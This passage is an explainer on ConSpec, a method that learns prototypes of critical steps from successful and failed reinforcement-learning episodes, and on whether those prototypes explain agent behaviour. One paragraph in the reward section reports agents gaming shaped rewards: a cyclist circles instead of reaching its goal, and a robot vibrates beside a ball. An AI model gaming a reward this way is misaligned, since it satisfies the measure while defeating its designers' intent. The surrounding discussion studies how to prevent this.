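# Prototypes of critical steps as explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

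## Background: delayed reward, critical steps and explanation by example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns a task by trial and error from a numerical reward. A trained agent usually picks its actions with a neural network, and it is hard to tell from the numbers inside that network why the agent chose one action over another. One way to make its behaviour easier to follow is to show people recordings of the few moments on which success depends. Contrastive Retrospection (ConSpec) is an algorithm that learns such moments as *prototypes*, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that each represent a kind of situation. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Retrospection*, built it mainly to speed up learning, but they also call its prototypes readily interpretable. Whether a prototype explains why an agent acts as it does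 depends on what an explanation is meant to provide and on how agents learn from delayed rewards.

### An agent, a key and a door

In a small grid world, an agent starts in a room that contains a key, then spends a long time in a waiting room where nothing it does matters, and finally reaches a locked door. It earns a reward for getting through the door, which it can open only with the key. *Optimizing Agent Behavior over Long Time Scales by Transporting Value* (Hung, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced this "key-to-door" task, with a middle phase in which the agent collects apples for separate points. In the simplest version that Sun and colleagues used, the agent has 10 time steps to fetch the key, 85 steps of plain waiting and 10 steps to leave by the door, and it earns 10 points if it succeeds.

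At each time step, the agent receives an *observation*, here a picture of 5 by 5 pixels, and picks an *action*, such as moving left. The *state* is the full situation of the world at that moment, which may include facts that are not in the observation. The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick an action from what it observes. An *episode*, or trajectory, is one complete attempt at the task, recorded as a sequence of observations, actions and rewards.

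The *return* from a given step is the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the episode. Most algorithms discount it by multiplying a reward k steps ahead by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. The *value* of a state is the average return from that state onwards under a given policy. With γ = 0.99, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, the 10 points at the door are worth just under 4 when the agent picks up the key, about 95 steps earlier. In their longest version, with four keys and 405 steps, the same 10 points are worth about 0.2 at the first key.

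### Why a late reward is hard to learn from

*Credit assignment* means determining which earlier steps were responsible for a later reward. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish it from exploration, which is how the agent comes across a success in the first place. Exploration produces the first episode in which the agent happens to take the key and later gets through the door. Credit assignment is then needed to work out from that one episode that taking the key mattered and wandering in the waiting room did not.

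The standard tool is the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each state to the value of the next one:

V(sₜ) = E[ rₜ + γ · V(sₜ₊₁) ]

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and E is the average over all random outcomes. Temporal-difference learning turns the equation into an update rule. After every step, the algorithm adds the reward received to the discounted estimate for the new state, then moves its estimate for the previous state part of the way towards that sum.

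Suppose all estimates start at zero and every moment of the wait counts as a separate state. The first success raises only the estimate for the last state before the reward. The next success slightly raises the estimate for the state before that, and so on backwards, one step per successful episode. The simplest form of the method therefore needs about 95 successes before the estimate at the key rises at all, and that first rise is vanishingly small because each update moves an estimate only part of the way to its target. Until then, nothing makes the policy take the key more often than chance would, so successes stay rare. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) proved in *RUDDER* that the number of updates needed to correct the estimates grows exponentially with the number of steps of delay. Refinements that pass value back over several steps at once help, but Sun and colleagues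 judge that they do not scale to very long delays.

An algorithm can also skip the chain, wait for the end of the episode and credit every action with the whole return. This makes learning noisy, because the effect of fetching the key is mixed with the effects of everything else that happened. Hung and colleagues derived that when the rewards of the middle phase vary a lot, the signal-to-noise ratio of learning in the early phase is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. Consistent with this, an agent in their experiments with an ordinary recurrent memory and no discounting learned to fetch the key when the apple rewards varied little, but did increasingly worse as the variance rose.

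Several algorithms connect the reward to the distant step directly. When the agent recalls a memory of the key room while standing at the door, Hung and colleagues' method adds the value predicted at the door to the reward of the remembered step. RUDDER trains a network to predict the return of the whole episode and assigns reward to the steps where the prediction changes. *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2021) fits each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier states and gives the agent those contributions as extra reward.

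Raposo and colleagues tested their method on a chain of 17 states in which the final reward depended on an earlier visit to one "trigger" state. The learned contribution was high at the trigger and close to zero elsewhere, so they called it interpretable. The idea that a signal made for credit assignment might also serve as an explanation therefore predates ConSpec.

### Critical steps and bottleneck states

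Pignatelli and colleagues understand credit as a measure of how *necessary* an action was for the outcome, which is more information than a ranking of actions from best to worst provides. In their example of a tiny world, the first action alone decides whether the agent will reach the reward. An optimal policy must still choose an action at every later step, but any action there is as good as any other. Credit distinguishes the first action from these later ones.

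A *critical step* is a step without which the attempt fails. Sun and colleagues give the example of a paper accepted at a conference, for which someone had to have the idea, run the experiments or do the mathematics, write the text and answer the reviewers. In the grid world, the critical steps are taking the key and going through the door. In some tasks, many different routes lead to the goal and no decision is common to all of them, so there are no critical steps. Credit then spreads thinly over the routes, and a search for critical steps will find nothing or, worse, spurious ones.

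An older idea, the *bottleneck state*, is close to this. McGovern and Barto (2001), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals*, define a bottleneck as a region of observations that the agent tends to visit on successful paths but not on unsuccessful ones. Their main example is a doorway between two rooms. Counting every visit was a poor way to find the doorway because the agent spends most of its time inside the rooms. Counting only the first visit to each state in an episode made the doorway stand out more, but the counts were still noisy and didn't properly account for unsuccessful paths.

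They therefore treated each episode as a bag of observations, positive if the attempt succeeded and negative if it failed, and scored every candidate state c by a quantity called diverse density:

DD(c) = ∏ (over successes) P(at least one observation belongs to c) × ∏ (over failures) P(no observation belongs to c)

A state scores high if it appears in every success and no failure. The agent then adopts the states that keep scoring high as sub-goals. McGovern and Barto mention having a key as another sub-goal that such a search might find. They also had to exclude by hand the states around the start and end of an episode, which would otherwise have scored high because every successful attempt contains them. Appearing in every success is thus weak evidence that a state is informative.

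McGovern and Barto allow for candidates more abstract than single states, but they searched over single states. That is enough to find a doorway in a fixed cell, but not to find the critical step in the task that Sun and colleagues call OrangeTree. In a three-dimensional room, the agent finds two objects, one round or spiky and one flat, and can pick up one of them. After some time in a waiting room, it comes to an orange tree, whose fruit it can reach only by standing on a flat object. The critical step is picking up *any* flat object. The object may be a box or a table, in any of six colours in training, and the agent may approach it from any side. Each observation is 84 by 84 pixels with three colour values each, or 21,168 numbers, and most of them change when the agent turns its head slightly.

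A step such as "has picked up a flat object" can be recognised by a function that takes in any observation and returns a high number when the step has just happened. ConSpec builds this function from a neural network, which encodes the observation as a vector, and a prototype with which the vector is compared. Because the network can map very different images to similar vectors, one prototype can cover an unlimited set of states. A list of states would never be complete, and it would have no entry for a black table if no black table had come up in training. Counting near matches to the listed states would not solve this, because a red box may well be closer, pixel by pixel, to a red ball than to a green table.

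People can't read a vector of several hundred numbers the way they can read a list of doorways, so they have to look at the cases that match a prototype to find out what it stands for.

### Explanation by example

The best-known system of this kind classifies photographs. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, trained their network, ProtoPNet, to recognise 200 species of birds. It works in four steps:

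1. A convolutional network, the usual type for images, turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a vector in each cell that encodes one patch of the picture.
2. The network computes the distance d between each patch and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a small constant. The closer the match, the higher the score.
3. For each prototype it keeps only the best score in the whole picture. Ten prototypes belong to each species.
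4. A weighted sum of these scores gives the verdict on each species.

For one photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the prototype for a clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954 and the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The resulting explanation in *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) is that the bird is a clay-colored sparrow because its head and wing bars look like those of prototypical clay-colored sparrows.

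During training, a prototype can end up anywhere in the space of encoded patches, including at points that correspond to no actual picture. Chen and colleagues therefore move each one onto the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that the photograph can illustrate it. A *prototype* is a vector that the program computes with, while an *exemplar* is a real case that a person looks at. The two coincide in ProtoPNet after the move, which makes it easy to overlook a distinction that matters a good deal for agents. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, do something similar for agents, learning one vector per action and then replacing it with the nearest recorded state. ConSpec's prototypes remain free vectors, so a person has to interpret them through stored episodes.

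The exemplar may mislead where it differs from the vector. A recording in which the agent picks up a red box fits "flat object" and "red object" equally well. Even with ProtoPNet, a reader cannot tell from the photograph which feature of the bird's head produced the score, and *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a further explanation to the prototypes themselves. Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning*, object that the prototypes of such networks usually repeat one another, so a long list may contain few distinct reasons.

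ProtoPNet's prototypes get their meaning from the labels of the training pictures, which are names of species. An agent's episodes have more than one kind of label. Training on the outcome of the episode yields *success prototypes*, which match something in the successes and nothing in the failures, as in ConSpec. Training on the policy's action yields *action prototypes*, as in the explainers ProtoX and PW-Net. The arithmetic is much the same in both cases, but success prototypes carry information about the outcome and action prototypes about the policy's action.

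### Three claims that an explanation can make

Someone who explains an agent's behaviour by showing a recording of it taking the key may mean that the task requires the key. This is a claim about the environment, so it holds for every policy, including one that never touches the key and always fails. One can establish it from the rules of the task, or by resetting an episode to the moment before the agent takes the key, making the agent leave it, and observing what happens at the door. Comparing past successes with past failures only suggests it. If a lamp stands beside the key, every successful episode will also show the agent walking past the lamp, though the task does not require the lamp. Pignatelli and colleagues note that such correlations are much easier to learn than causal influence, which is notoriously hard to recover from associations alone.

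The person may instead mean that the policy responds to the key. A policy might learn a fixed route to a key that always lies in the same corner, such as three cells right and two up. The agent would then collect the key every time, as the task requires, but seeing the key would not affect its actions. A policy can also respond consistently to what it observes in a way the task does not require, for example by circling clockwise whenever it is in the waiting room.

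Claims about a policy need to be tested on the policy itself. One measure is *fidelity*, the share of cases in which an explanatory model picks the same action as the policy. *ProtoX* (Ragodos, Lin and colleagues, 2022) aims for high fidelity, regardless of how well the explanatory model itself would perform the task. A stronger test is to move or repaint the key and record whether the agent's actions change. ProtoPNet has an advantage here because its similarity scores are part of the computation that produces its classification. ConSpec's scores contribute to the agent's reward during training, but the trained policy picks its actions with a separate network.

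Finally, the claim may be that the recording helps people predict what the agent will do. Only a study with people can test this, by asking them about situations they have not yet seen and comparing their answers with those of people who had no explanation. Whether the recording helps need not depend on whether the other two claims are true. A correct explanation may not improve people's predictions, because it is too abstract or because they generalise from the exemplar in the wrong direction. People can also make correct predictions from a false belief. In the corner example, someone who wrongly believes that the agent heads for the key will predict its route correctly as long as the key stays where it is.

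## How ConSpec learns prototypes from successes and failures

ConSpec extends an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm, called the *backbone*. In most of the experiments by Sun and colleagues, the backbone is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard method that collects a batch of episodes with the current policy, adjusts the policy network slightly and repeats. ConSpec uses the same batches but has its own network and its own memory of past episodes, and it influences the agent by adding to the reward.

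### From an observation to a match score

At each time step, an encoder turns the observation into a vector z. In the grid world the encoder is a small convolutional network with 32 channels, and in OrangeTree and the Atari video games it is a much larger one. A second network g with two layers, the *projection*, maps z to another vector, which has 1,010 numbers in the grid world and 100 in the larger tasks. Each prototype h is a vector of the same length. The *match score* of prototype i at step t of episode k is the cosine similarity between the prototype and the projected observation:

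sᵢₖₜ = cos(hᵢ, g(zₖₜ)) = hᵢ · g(zₖₜ) / (‖hᵢ‖ ‖g(zₖₜ)‖)

The score is 1 if the two vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, regardless of their lengths. Training adjusts the encoder, the projection and the prototypes together, so a match can improve because the prototype moves or because the network represents the observation differently. The second change can bring the representations of a red box and a green table close together. ConSpec has no decoder to turn a prototype into an image.

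For each episode, training uses only the highest score that a prototype reaches at any step, much as ProtoPNet keeps only the best-matching patch of a photograph. The same prototype can therefore match the agent taking the key at step 4 in one episode and at step 9 in another. The designer chooses the number of prototypes in advance. Sun and colleagues used eight in most experiments, three for a set of Atari games, and 20 for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are especially rare.

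### Sorting episodes into successes and failures

ConSpec needs only one label per episode, "success" or "failure". Sun and colleagues describe three ways to assign it. When rewards are rare, an episode is a success if the agent obtained one of them and a failure otherwise. When rewards are frequent, the successes can be the k episodes with the highest total reward. When the agent is given a goal, an episode is a success if it reaches that goal. Their experiments mostly use the first definition, and they leave the third for future work.

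On Atari games, ConSpec took the highest-scoring episodes in each batch of eight as successes and drew the failures at random from the rest. It also averaged the 20 best match scores in each episode instead of taking the single best one. Under this definition of success, an episode with 300 points may be a success early in training and a failure later, when the agent usually scores more. The failures don't necessarily lack anything the game requires, so a prototype trained on them marks what distinguishes the agent's better attempts from its worse ones at that stage. A prototype can stand for a critical step in the strict sense only if success has a fixed meaning, such as getting through the door.

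ConSpec stores episodes in two buffers, one for 16 successes and one for 16 failures, and new episodes replace the oldest ones. Each batch can add at most two successes but any number of failures. Sun and colleagues took this imbalance from contrastive learning on images, where it helps to have many negative examples for each positive one. In the grid world, where a batch has 16 episodes, replacing everything in a full success buffer takes at least eight batches, but a single batch can replace the whole failure buffer if every episode fails. The stored failures therefore tend to come from the current policy, while the successes may come from older versions of it.

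The buffers hold raw observations, which the current encoder processes again at every update, because stored vectors would become outdated as soon as the encoder changed. When memory was limited, each update used a random subset of the buffers, with eight episodes of each kind in OrangeTree and four in the Atari games.

ConSpec cannot compare successes with failures until exploration has produced a success. In Montezuma's Revenge, training of the combined system started only after the agent had achieved at least two successes by chance.

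### The loss

A *loss* is a number that training tries to make small. ConSpec's loss has three terms:

L = Σᵢ (average over successes of |1 − maxₜ sᵢₖₜ|)
  + Σᵢ (average over failures of |maxₜ sᵢₖₜ|)
  + (α/H) · Σ over pairs i ≠ j, Σ over successes k, of |cos(pᵢₖ, pⱼₖ)|

The success term is small if every prototype matches at least one step in every success almost perfectly. The failure term is small if no prototype matches any step in a failure well. The last term, the diversity term, discourages prototypes from matching the same steps. Here H is the number of prototypes, α is a weight that Sun and colleagues set to 0.2, and pᵢₖ is the series of prototype i's scores across all of episode k, after a softmax. A softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides the results by their sum, giving positive weights that add up to 1.

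Like McGovern and Barto's diverse density, the success and failure terms favor a state that occurs in every success and no failure. But diverse density multiplies probabilities, so a single failure that certainly contains the state makes the product zero. ConSpec averages over episodes, so a perfect match to a prototype in one of 16 failures raises the failure term by only 1/16.

Suppose there are two prototypes, one success and one failure, each three steps long, with these match scores:

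| | Success, steps 1 to 3 | Best | Failure, steps 1 to 3 | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype 1 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Prototype 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.2 |

The success term is (1 − 0.9) + (1 − 0.8) = 0.3. The failure term is 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. Most of the loss comes from prototype 1, which matches the observation at step 2 of the failure almost as well as the one at step 2 of the success. The next update should widen the gap between prototype 1's scores for these two observations. Because only the best score counts, the two terms don't directly affect the other steps.

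For the diversity term, the softmax turns the scores of prototype 1 in the success into the weights (0.23, 0.51, 0.26) and those of prototype 2 into (0.25, 0.28, 0.46). The cosine similarity of the two is 0.87. The pair appears twice in the sum, as (1, 2) and as (2, 1). Since α/H is 0.2/2 = 0.1, the diversity term is 0.1 × 2 × 0.87 ≈ 0.17. The whole loss is about 1.37.

The value of 0.87 is surprisingly high for two prototypes that peak at different steps. Without the softmax, the similarity of the two series would be only 0.55. Sun and colleagues apply the softmax to concentrate the weight on a few steps, but a plain softmax spreads the weight more evenly when the numbers are as close together as cosines. Since a cosine lies between −1 and 1, the largest weight is at most e² ≈ 7.4 times the smallest.

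In a long episode the weights become nearly flat. The simplest key-to-door task lasts 105 steps. If each prototype scores 0.9 at one step and 0 at all others, the peak receives about 2% of the weight and every other step about 1%. Two prototypes that peak at different steps then have a similarity of 0.98, compared with 1 if they peak at the same step. With eight prototypes and 16 successes, moving one prototype of an overlapping pair to a step of its own lowers the loss by about 0.015, which is less than the loss would rise if that prototype's best match dropped from 0.90 to 0.88.

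The usual remedy is to divide the scores by a small number, the *temperature*, before the softmax. With a temperature of 0.1, the similarity in the three-step example falls from 0.87 to less than 0.01. The paper doesn't mention a temperature, so readers would have to check the released code to see whether the experiments used one. If they didn't, the diversity term can't have done much to separate the prototypes in long episodes. Sun and colleagues report that prototypes settled on different keys, but the prototypes' different random starting points may then have contributed more to this than the diversity term.

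For Montezuma's Revenge, ConSpec replaces the pairwise comparison with a measure based on entropy, which is highest when weights are spread evenly. It adds up the series of all prototypes, scales the total to sum to 1 and rewards high entropy to encourage the prototypes to cover the episode as evenly as possible. This measure also depends on the sharpness of the softmax, because nearly flat series have almost the highest possible entropy whether or not the prototypes match different steps.

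### Training the prototypes and the agent together

The prototypes and the policy learn at the same time, in a cycle:

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. ConSpec labels them as successes or failures and updates the buffers.
3. It computes the match scores at every step of the new episodes, converts them into an intrinsic reward and adds this to the reward from the task.
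4. The backbone computes its usual loss from the total reward.
5. ConSpec computes its own loss from the episodes in the buffers.
6. A gradient step on the sum of the two losses updates the policy, the encoder, the projection and the prototypes.

ConSpec's learning rate is 0.002, ten times the agent's, so the prototypes can change faster than the policy that produces their data. They influence the reward from the beginning, before they represent anything specific.

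The cycle also creates a problem in tasks with several critical steps. Suppose the agent needs two keys, and prototype 1 has learned to match taking the first. The intrinsic reward leads the agent to take that key in almost every episode, but the agent still misses the second key and fails. The failure buffer soon fills with episodes where the agent takes the first key. The failure term then pushes down prototype 1's score for taking that key, and the prototype drifts away from a step it had correctly identified as critical.

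### Freezing the examples behind a prototype

To prevent this, ConSpec gives each prototype its own success and failure buffers and stops adding to them once the prototype separates the two kinds of episode well enough. For at least 25 consecutive gradient steps, the average best score in the successes must be above 0.6 and must exceed the average best score in the failures by more than 0.6. In the worked example, the gap is 0.2 for prototype 1 and exactly 0.6 for prototype 2, so neither qualifies. The first condition matters only if the average for the failures is negative, since otherwise the second guarantees it.

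Only the episodes are frozen, and the prototype vector continues to receive gradient updates on these frozen buffers. The encoder keeps changing as the other prototypes learn, so a fixed vector would gradually come to match different observations. Training the vector repeatedly on the same episodes keeps its meaning stable. Sun and colleagues call these episodes the *exemplars* that define the prototype, and compare this to neuroscience theories in which examples define semantic knowledge.

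The exemplars of one prototype are up to 16 successes and 16 failures, each a complete episode. To see what the prototype stands for, a person has to find the step with the highest match score in each success and look at the observation there. The successes alone would not be enough because, in a task with two keys, every success contains both, so the prototypes for the first and second key could have the same successes as exemplars. The two prototypes differ in which step matches best and in what the failures lack.

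Exemplars can also become outdated, because they show what the agent did around the time the prototype passed the threshold, and the policy may change a great deal afterwards. For example, a recording from the frozen buffer can show a clumsy route to the key that the final policy never takes.

Freezing preserves wrong prototypes as well as correct ones. For example, a prototype might match the lamp beside the key. The agent would then receive intrinsic reward for walking past the lamp without taking the key, which would lead to failures that contain the lamp. These failures would move the prototype away from the lamp, but only if they occurred before the buffers froze. The 25 gradient steps give some protection against this, but training in OrangeTree takes hundreds of steps. Freezing may not be necessary, since Sun and colleagues found that ConSpec learned the tasks with several keys equally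 well without it.

Freezing also takes memory. In Montezuma's Revenge, it would have required storing up to 640 episodes of up to 1,200 steps each (20 prototypes, two buffers per prototype and 16 episodes per buffer), so Sun and colleagues did not use it there. The exemplars of each prototype in that experiment therefore depend on what the buffers hold at a given time.

### Adding prototypes as needed

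In most experiments all prototypes train from the start, so there are usually more of them than critical steps. The simplest key-to-door task, for example, has two critical steps and eight prototypes. Because the success term pulls every prototype towards a match in every success, the six extra prototypes must either duplicate one of the others or match something else that successes have in common.

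In Montezuma's Revenge and in tasks with continuous control, where actions are amounts such as forces instead of choices from a list, Sun and colleagues started training with three prototypes. ConSpec then added prototypes one at a time, and only when the existing ones separated successes from failures by the same threshold of 0.6. This helps someone who wants to read the prototypes as a list of critical steps, because the list grows only after its earlier entries have proved able to separate the episodes. The diversity term is still needed to push new prototypes to differ from earlier ones.

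### Rewarding the agent for a match

Sun and colleagues give two formulas for the intrinsic reward. Both first set all match scores of 0.6 or less to zero. Write ŝᵢₜ for the filtered score of prototype i at step t. The simpler form of the reward is

r̃ₜ = λ · Σᵢ ŝᵢₜ, counting prototype i only if ŝᵢₜ is its highest score between steps t − 3 and t + 3

The weight λ is 0.2 in the tasks with keys and 0.5 in OrangeTree and the Atari games. The seven-step window keeps ConSpec from rewarding the same event several times in a row as the score rises and falls.

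In the worked example, the agent receives a reward of 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 at step 2 of the success, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 at step 3 of the success, and 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 at step 2 of the failure. ConSpec gives rewards in failed episodes by design, because an agent that has taken the first of two keys should learn to do so again. But prototype 1 does not yet distinguish the two observations, so the agent may be receiving the 0.14 for something that only resembles the critical step.

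The simpler form can also reward the right state too often. If the agent leaves the matched state and returns to it four or more steps later, it collects the reward again. If it stands still and the score stays exactly the same, every step is tied for the highest in its window, and ConSpec rewards all of them. The experiments rescale rewards to the range from 0 to 1. If that turns the 10 points at the door into 1 and leaves the intrinsic reward unchanged, the door is worth about 0.38 when the agent takes the key, which is less than three intrinsic rewards of 0.18. In the key-to-door task, the agent has only 10 steps in the first room, which limits how many times it can collect the intrinsic reward there, but other tasks have no such limit.

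Agents have exploited rewards of this kind. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) describes a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles, and a football robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand beside it and vibrate. Sun and colleagues saw no harm from the simpler form in their Atari experiments, and they suggest that ConSpec gives reward too rarely to cause instability. This explanation is plausible for the games they tried, but it doesn't guarantee stability in other tasks.

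### A reward that cancels out

The other formula pays for changes in the match score:

r̃ₜ = λ · Σᵢ (γ · ŝᵢₜ − ŝᵢ,ₜ₋₁)

Here γ is the backbone's discount factor. This is *potential-based reward shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A *potential* Φ assigns a number to every state, and the agent receives γ times the potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. In ConSpec, the potential at step t is Φₜ = λ · Σᵢ ŝᵢₜ.

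Add up these rewards over an episode of T steps, with the usual discounting:

(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γΦ_T − Φ_T₋₁) = γᵀΦ_T − Φ₀

The +γΦ₁ in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ₁ in the next, and the same cancellation happens at every later step, so only the first and last terms of the sum remain. Φ₀ depends only on where the episode starts, which the policy cannot influence. If the potential at the end is zero, the shaping reward adds the same amount to the return of every policy from a given start, so the set of optimal policies does not change.

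In the worked example, the first prototype's filtered scores in the success are (0, 0.9, 0). With λ = 0.5, the value for this form in the tasks with keys, and γ = 0.99, the agent receives 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.4455 on entering the matched state and −0.5 × 0.9 = −0.45 on leaving it. Discounted by one step, the loss is also 0.4455, so the two cancel and the agent gains nothing by returning to the state, however often it does so. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that single moves within a loop can still earn a positive reward, but no policy can raise its return by looping.

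A reward that always cancels out can still speed up learning. Q-learning estimates the value of every action in every state. Wiewiora proved in 2003 that when these estimates are stored in a table, potential-based shaping has the same effect on learning as starting them at Φ instead of zero. The agent therefore begins with higher estimates in states with a high potential, and experience gradually corrects them. Bahrpeyma notes that the proof does not automatically extend to neural networks. For ConSpec, the help is probably brief if a prototype matches for only a single step, because the bonus is subtracted again at the next one. The effect lasts longer if the match persists, for instance while the picture shows that the key is gone. Sun and colleagues report that this potential-based form also solved the tasks with several keys.

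The proof requires the potential to be zero at the end of an episode. Otherwise γᵀΦ_T is left over, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to end up. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) calls this the only requirement on the potential when episodes have a finite length. The formula that Sun and colleagues print does not set the potential to zero at the last observation of a success, which a prototype for going through the final door would naturally match. Suppose a task had two exits, worth 10 and 10.3 points, and a prototype matched only the first, with a score of 0.9. The agent would receive an extra 0.4455 for ending there and come to prefer the worse exit. In the key-to-door task, the extra reward is probably harmless because it goes to success itself. Setting the potential of the last state to zero, as Grześ described in 2017,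 fixes the problem. Bahrpeyma stresses that the designer has to impose this explicitly when the potential is learned, because learning will not necessarily produce it.

### What changes while the prototypes are still learning

The argument so far assumes a fixed potential, but ConSpec's potential changes with every update of the encoder and the prototypes. Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that the sum still telescopes when the potential changes, provided that the value added when the agent arrives in a state is the same one subtracted when it leaves. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* concludes from this that a potential can keep improving throughout training without biasing the agent towards worse policies.

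Bahrpeyma reads the theorem more narrowly. If the potential depends on the learner's parameters or stored episodes, as ConSpec's does, the proof applies to a larger process that includes them, so it does not show that the optimal policies of the original task are preserved.

ConSpec avoids part of this difficulty because it scores each batch after the agent has played it, using the network as it was before the update on that batch. The potential is therefore fixed within each episode, and no action in the batch can affect the potential that scores it. If the potential is zero at the end of each episode, every batch has the same optimal policies as the task. Bahrpeyma describes a similar case, in which stored experience is rescored with the current potential, as a sequence of separate problems, each with a fixed potential. The theorem does not establish whether optimisation succeeds on such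 a sequence.

The learner's value estimates go out of date when the potential changes. A potential Φ makes the optimal value of every action in a state lower than in the original task by exactly Φ. If the match score in some state rises from 0.59 to 0.61, it crosses the filter's threshold, and with λ = 0.5 the potential jumps from 0 to about 0.3. All actions in that state lose the same amount, so their ranking stays the same, but the value network has to learn the new values. Until it does, its errors can push the policy in either direction. This disturbance should fade as the prototypes settle, which is another reason to keep their exemplars fixed.

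None of these guarantees covers the simpler form, which Sun and colleagues used in most of their experiments. Forbes and colleagues' method for converting intrinsic rewards into a potential-based form requires that a reward not depend on what the agent does later. The simpler form does not meet this requirement because its window extends three steps ahead.

### The prototypes and the policy use separate networks

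Sun and colleagues gave ConSpec its own encoder, the same size as the agent's but with separate weights, to prevent the two from interfering with each other. Many systems with an additional training signal let it share an encoder with the policy. ConSpec's encoder processes the observation to produce the match score, while the agent's encoder processes it to produce the action. Adding the two losses together does not mix the networks, because the backbone treats the intrinsic reward as a given number and each loss adjusts only its own network's weights.

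The policy and the prototypes affect each other indirectly. The policy produces episodes, the episodes shape the prototypes, the prototypes determine the intrinsic reward, and the reward changes the policy. A prototype therefore reflects the behaviour of earlier policies, but ConSpec learns it without using the policy network's internals. If ConSpec started from the same weights, two agents that produced the same episodes for different internal reasons would lead to the same prototypes. For example, one agent might walk a memorised route to a key in a fixed corner, while the other looks for the key.

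The experiment on Montezuma's Revenge may be a partial exception. Its success buffer also held *recurrent states*, the contents of a network's short-term memory, and the algorithm replayed a stored success to the agent at every iteration to refresh these states. The paper does not make clear whether the memory belonged to the policy network or to ConSpec's own network. If it belonged to the policy network, some information from inside the policy reached the prototypes in that experiment.

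Deleting ConSpec's encoder, prototypes and buffers after training would not change how the agent acts. During training, the intrinsic reward rewarded the policy for reaching states that matched the prototypes, so the trained policy can reasonably be expected to respond to some of the same features. But the encoder may represent an object's flatness while the policy network relies on its outline or its position in the room, and the match score would be the same whether or not the two networks used the same feature.

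## Theoretical arguments: when comparing successes with failures finds critical steps

ConSpec's prototypes come from comparing successful episodes with failed ones, so they can mark what a task requires only if that comparison can reveal it. Simple arithmetic shows when it can.

### Looking back from success

Most credit-assignment methods learn to predict reward from what the agent has observed so far. Sun and colleagues argue that it is easier to start from a success and work out which steps must have come before it. In their example, anyone who knows that a conference paper was accepted can be sure that each earlier step happened without checking the others.

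Suppose an agent needs four keys to succeed and takes each of them in 10% of episodes, independently of the others. Taking key A raises the chance of success only from 0 to 0.1%, because the agent will probably miss at least one of the other three. A method that predicts success from key A alone therefore gets almost no signal. To predict success well, it has to consider the four keys together, in 16 combinations of taken and missed. In successful episodes, however, the agent took every key 100% of the time, so a learner that starts from successes can look for each key separately. It needs a success first, though, and the agent succeeds in only one of every 10,000 episodes on average.

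The argument rests on the assumption that critical steps are independent of one another given success:

P(c₁, …, cₙ | success) = P(c₁ | success) × … × P(cₙ | success)

Sun and colleagues say that this holds in many situations. It always holds for strictly necessary steps, whether or not the steps depend on one another in the agent's behaviour, because every probability in the equation is 1. In their main tasks with several keys, the agent can take a later key only if it has taken the earlier ones, while in another version it can take any key without the others. The equation holds for both. The argument therefore depends on the assumption that every success contains the same steps.

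That assumption fails if a door opens with either of two keys. If the agent takes each key independently in 10% of episodes, 190 out of 1,000 episodes succeed: 10 with both keys, 90 with only key A and 90 with only key B. Key A occurs in 53% of all successes but in 100% of the successes without key B, so the two are no longer independent given success. Someone who examines one key at a time will find that neither is necessary and miss that the agent needs at least one of them.

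### Necessary, sufficient and merely associated steps

ConSpec uses the failures to rule out steps that every attempt contains, such as the wait, but this changes what it looks for.

A step is *necessary* if no attempt succeeds without it, and *sufficient* if every attempt that includes it succeeds. It is *associated* with success if it is more common in successes than in failures, for whatever reason. A critical step is necessary but need not be sufficient. The success term of ConSpec's loss favours necessary steps and the failure term favours sufficient ones, so together they favour steps that are both. A step that is necessary but not sufficient raises the loss whenever the agent takes it but fails for another reason.

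In the tasks with several keys, Sun and colleagues define success as going through the final door, so that event is both necessary and sufficient for success. Every prototype could lower its part of the success and failure terms to zero by matching that one event. Only the diversity term and the prototypes' different starting points work against this.

The small buffers add some uncertainty, because a step can appear in every stored success without being necessary. If episodes are independent, a step that occurs in only 83% of successes will still appear in all 16 stored successes about one time in twenty. Episodes from similar policies resemble one another, so the real risk is higher.

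### How mastering a step hides it

The table compares 1,000 episodes from each of two policies on a task that requires two keys, A and B, which the agent can take independently. The early policy takes each key 10% of the time, and the later policy takes key A 95% of the time.

| | Early policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Both keys (success) | 10 | 95 |
| Only key A | 90 | 855 |
| Only key B | 90 | 5 |
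| Neither key | 810 | 45 |
| Share of failures with key A | 9% | 94% |
| Share of failures with key B | 9% | 0.6% |

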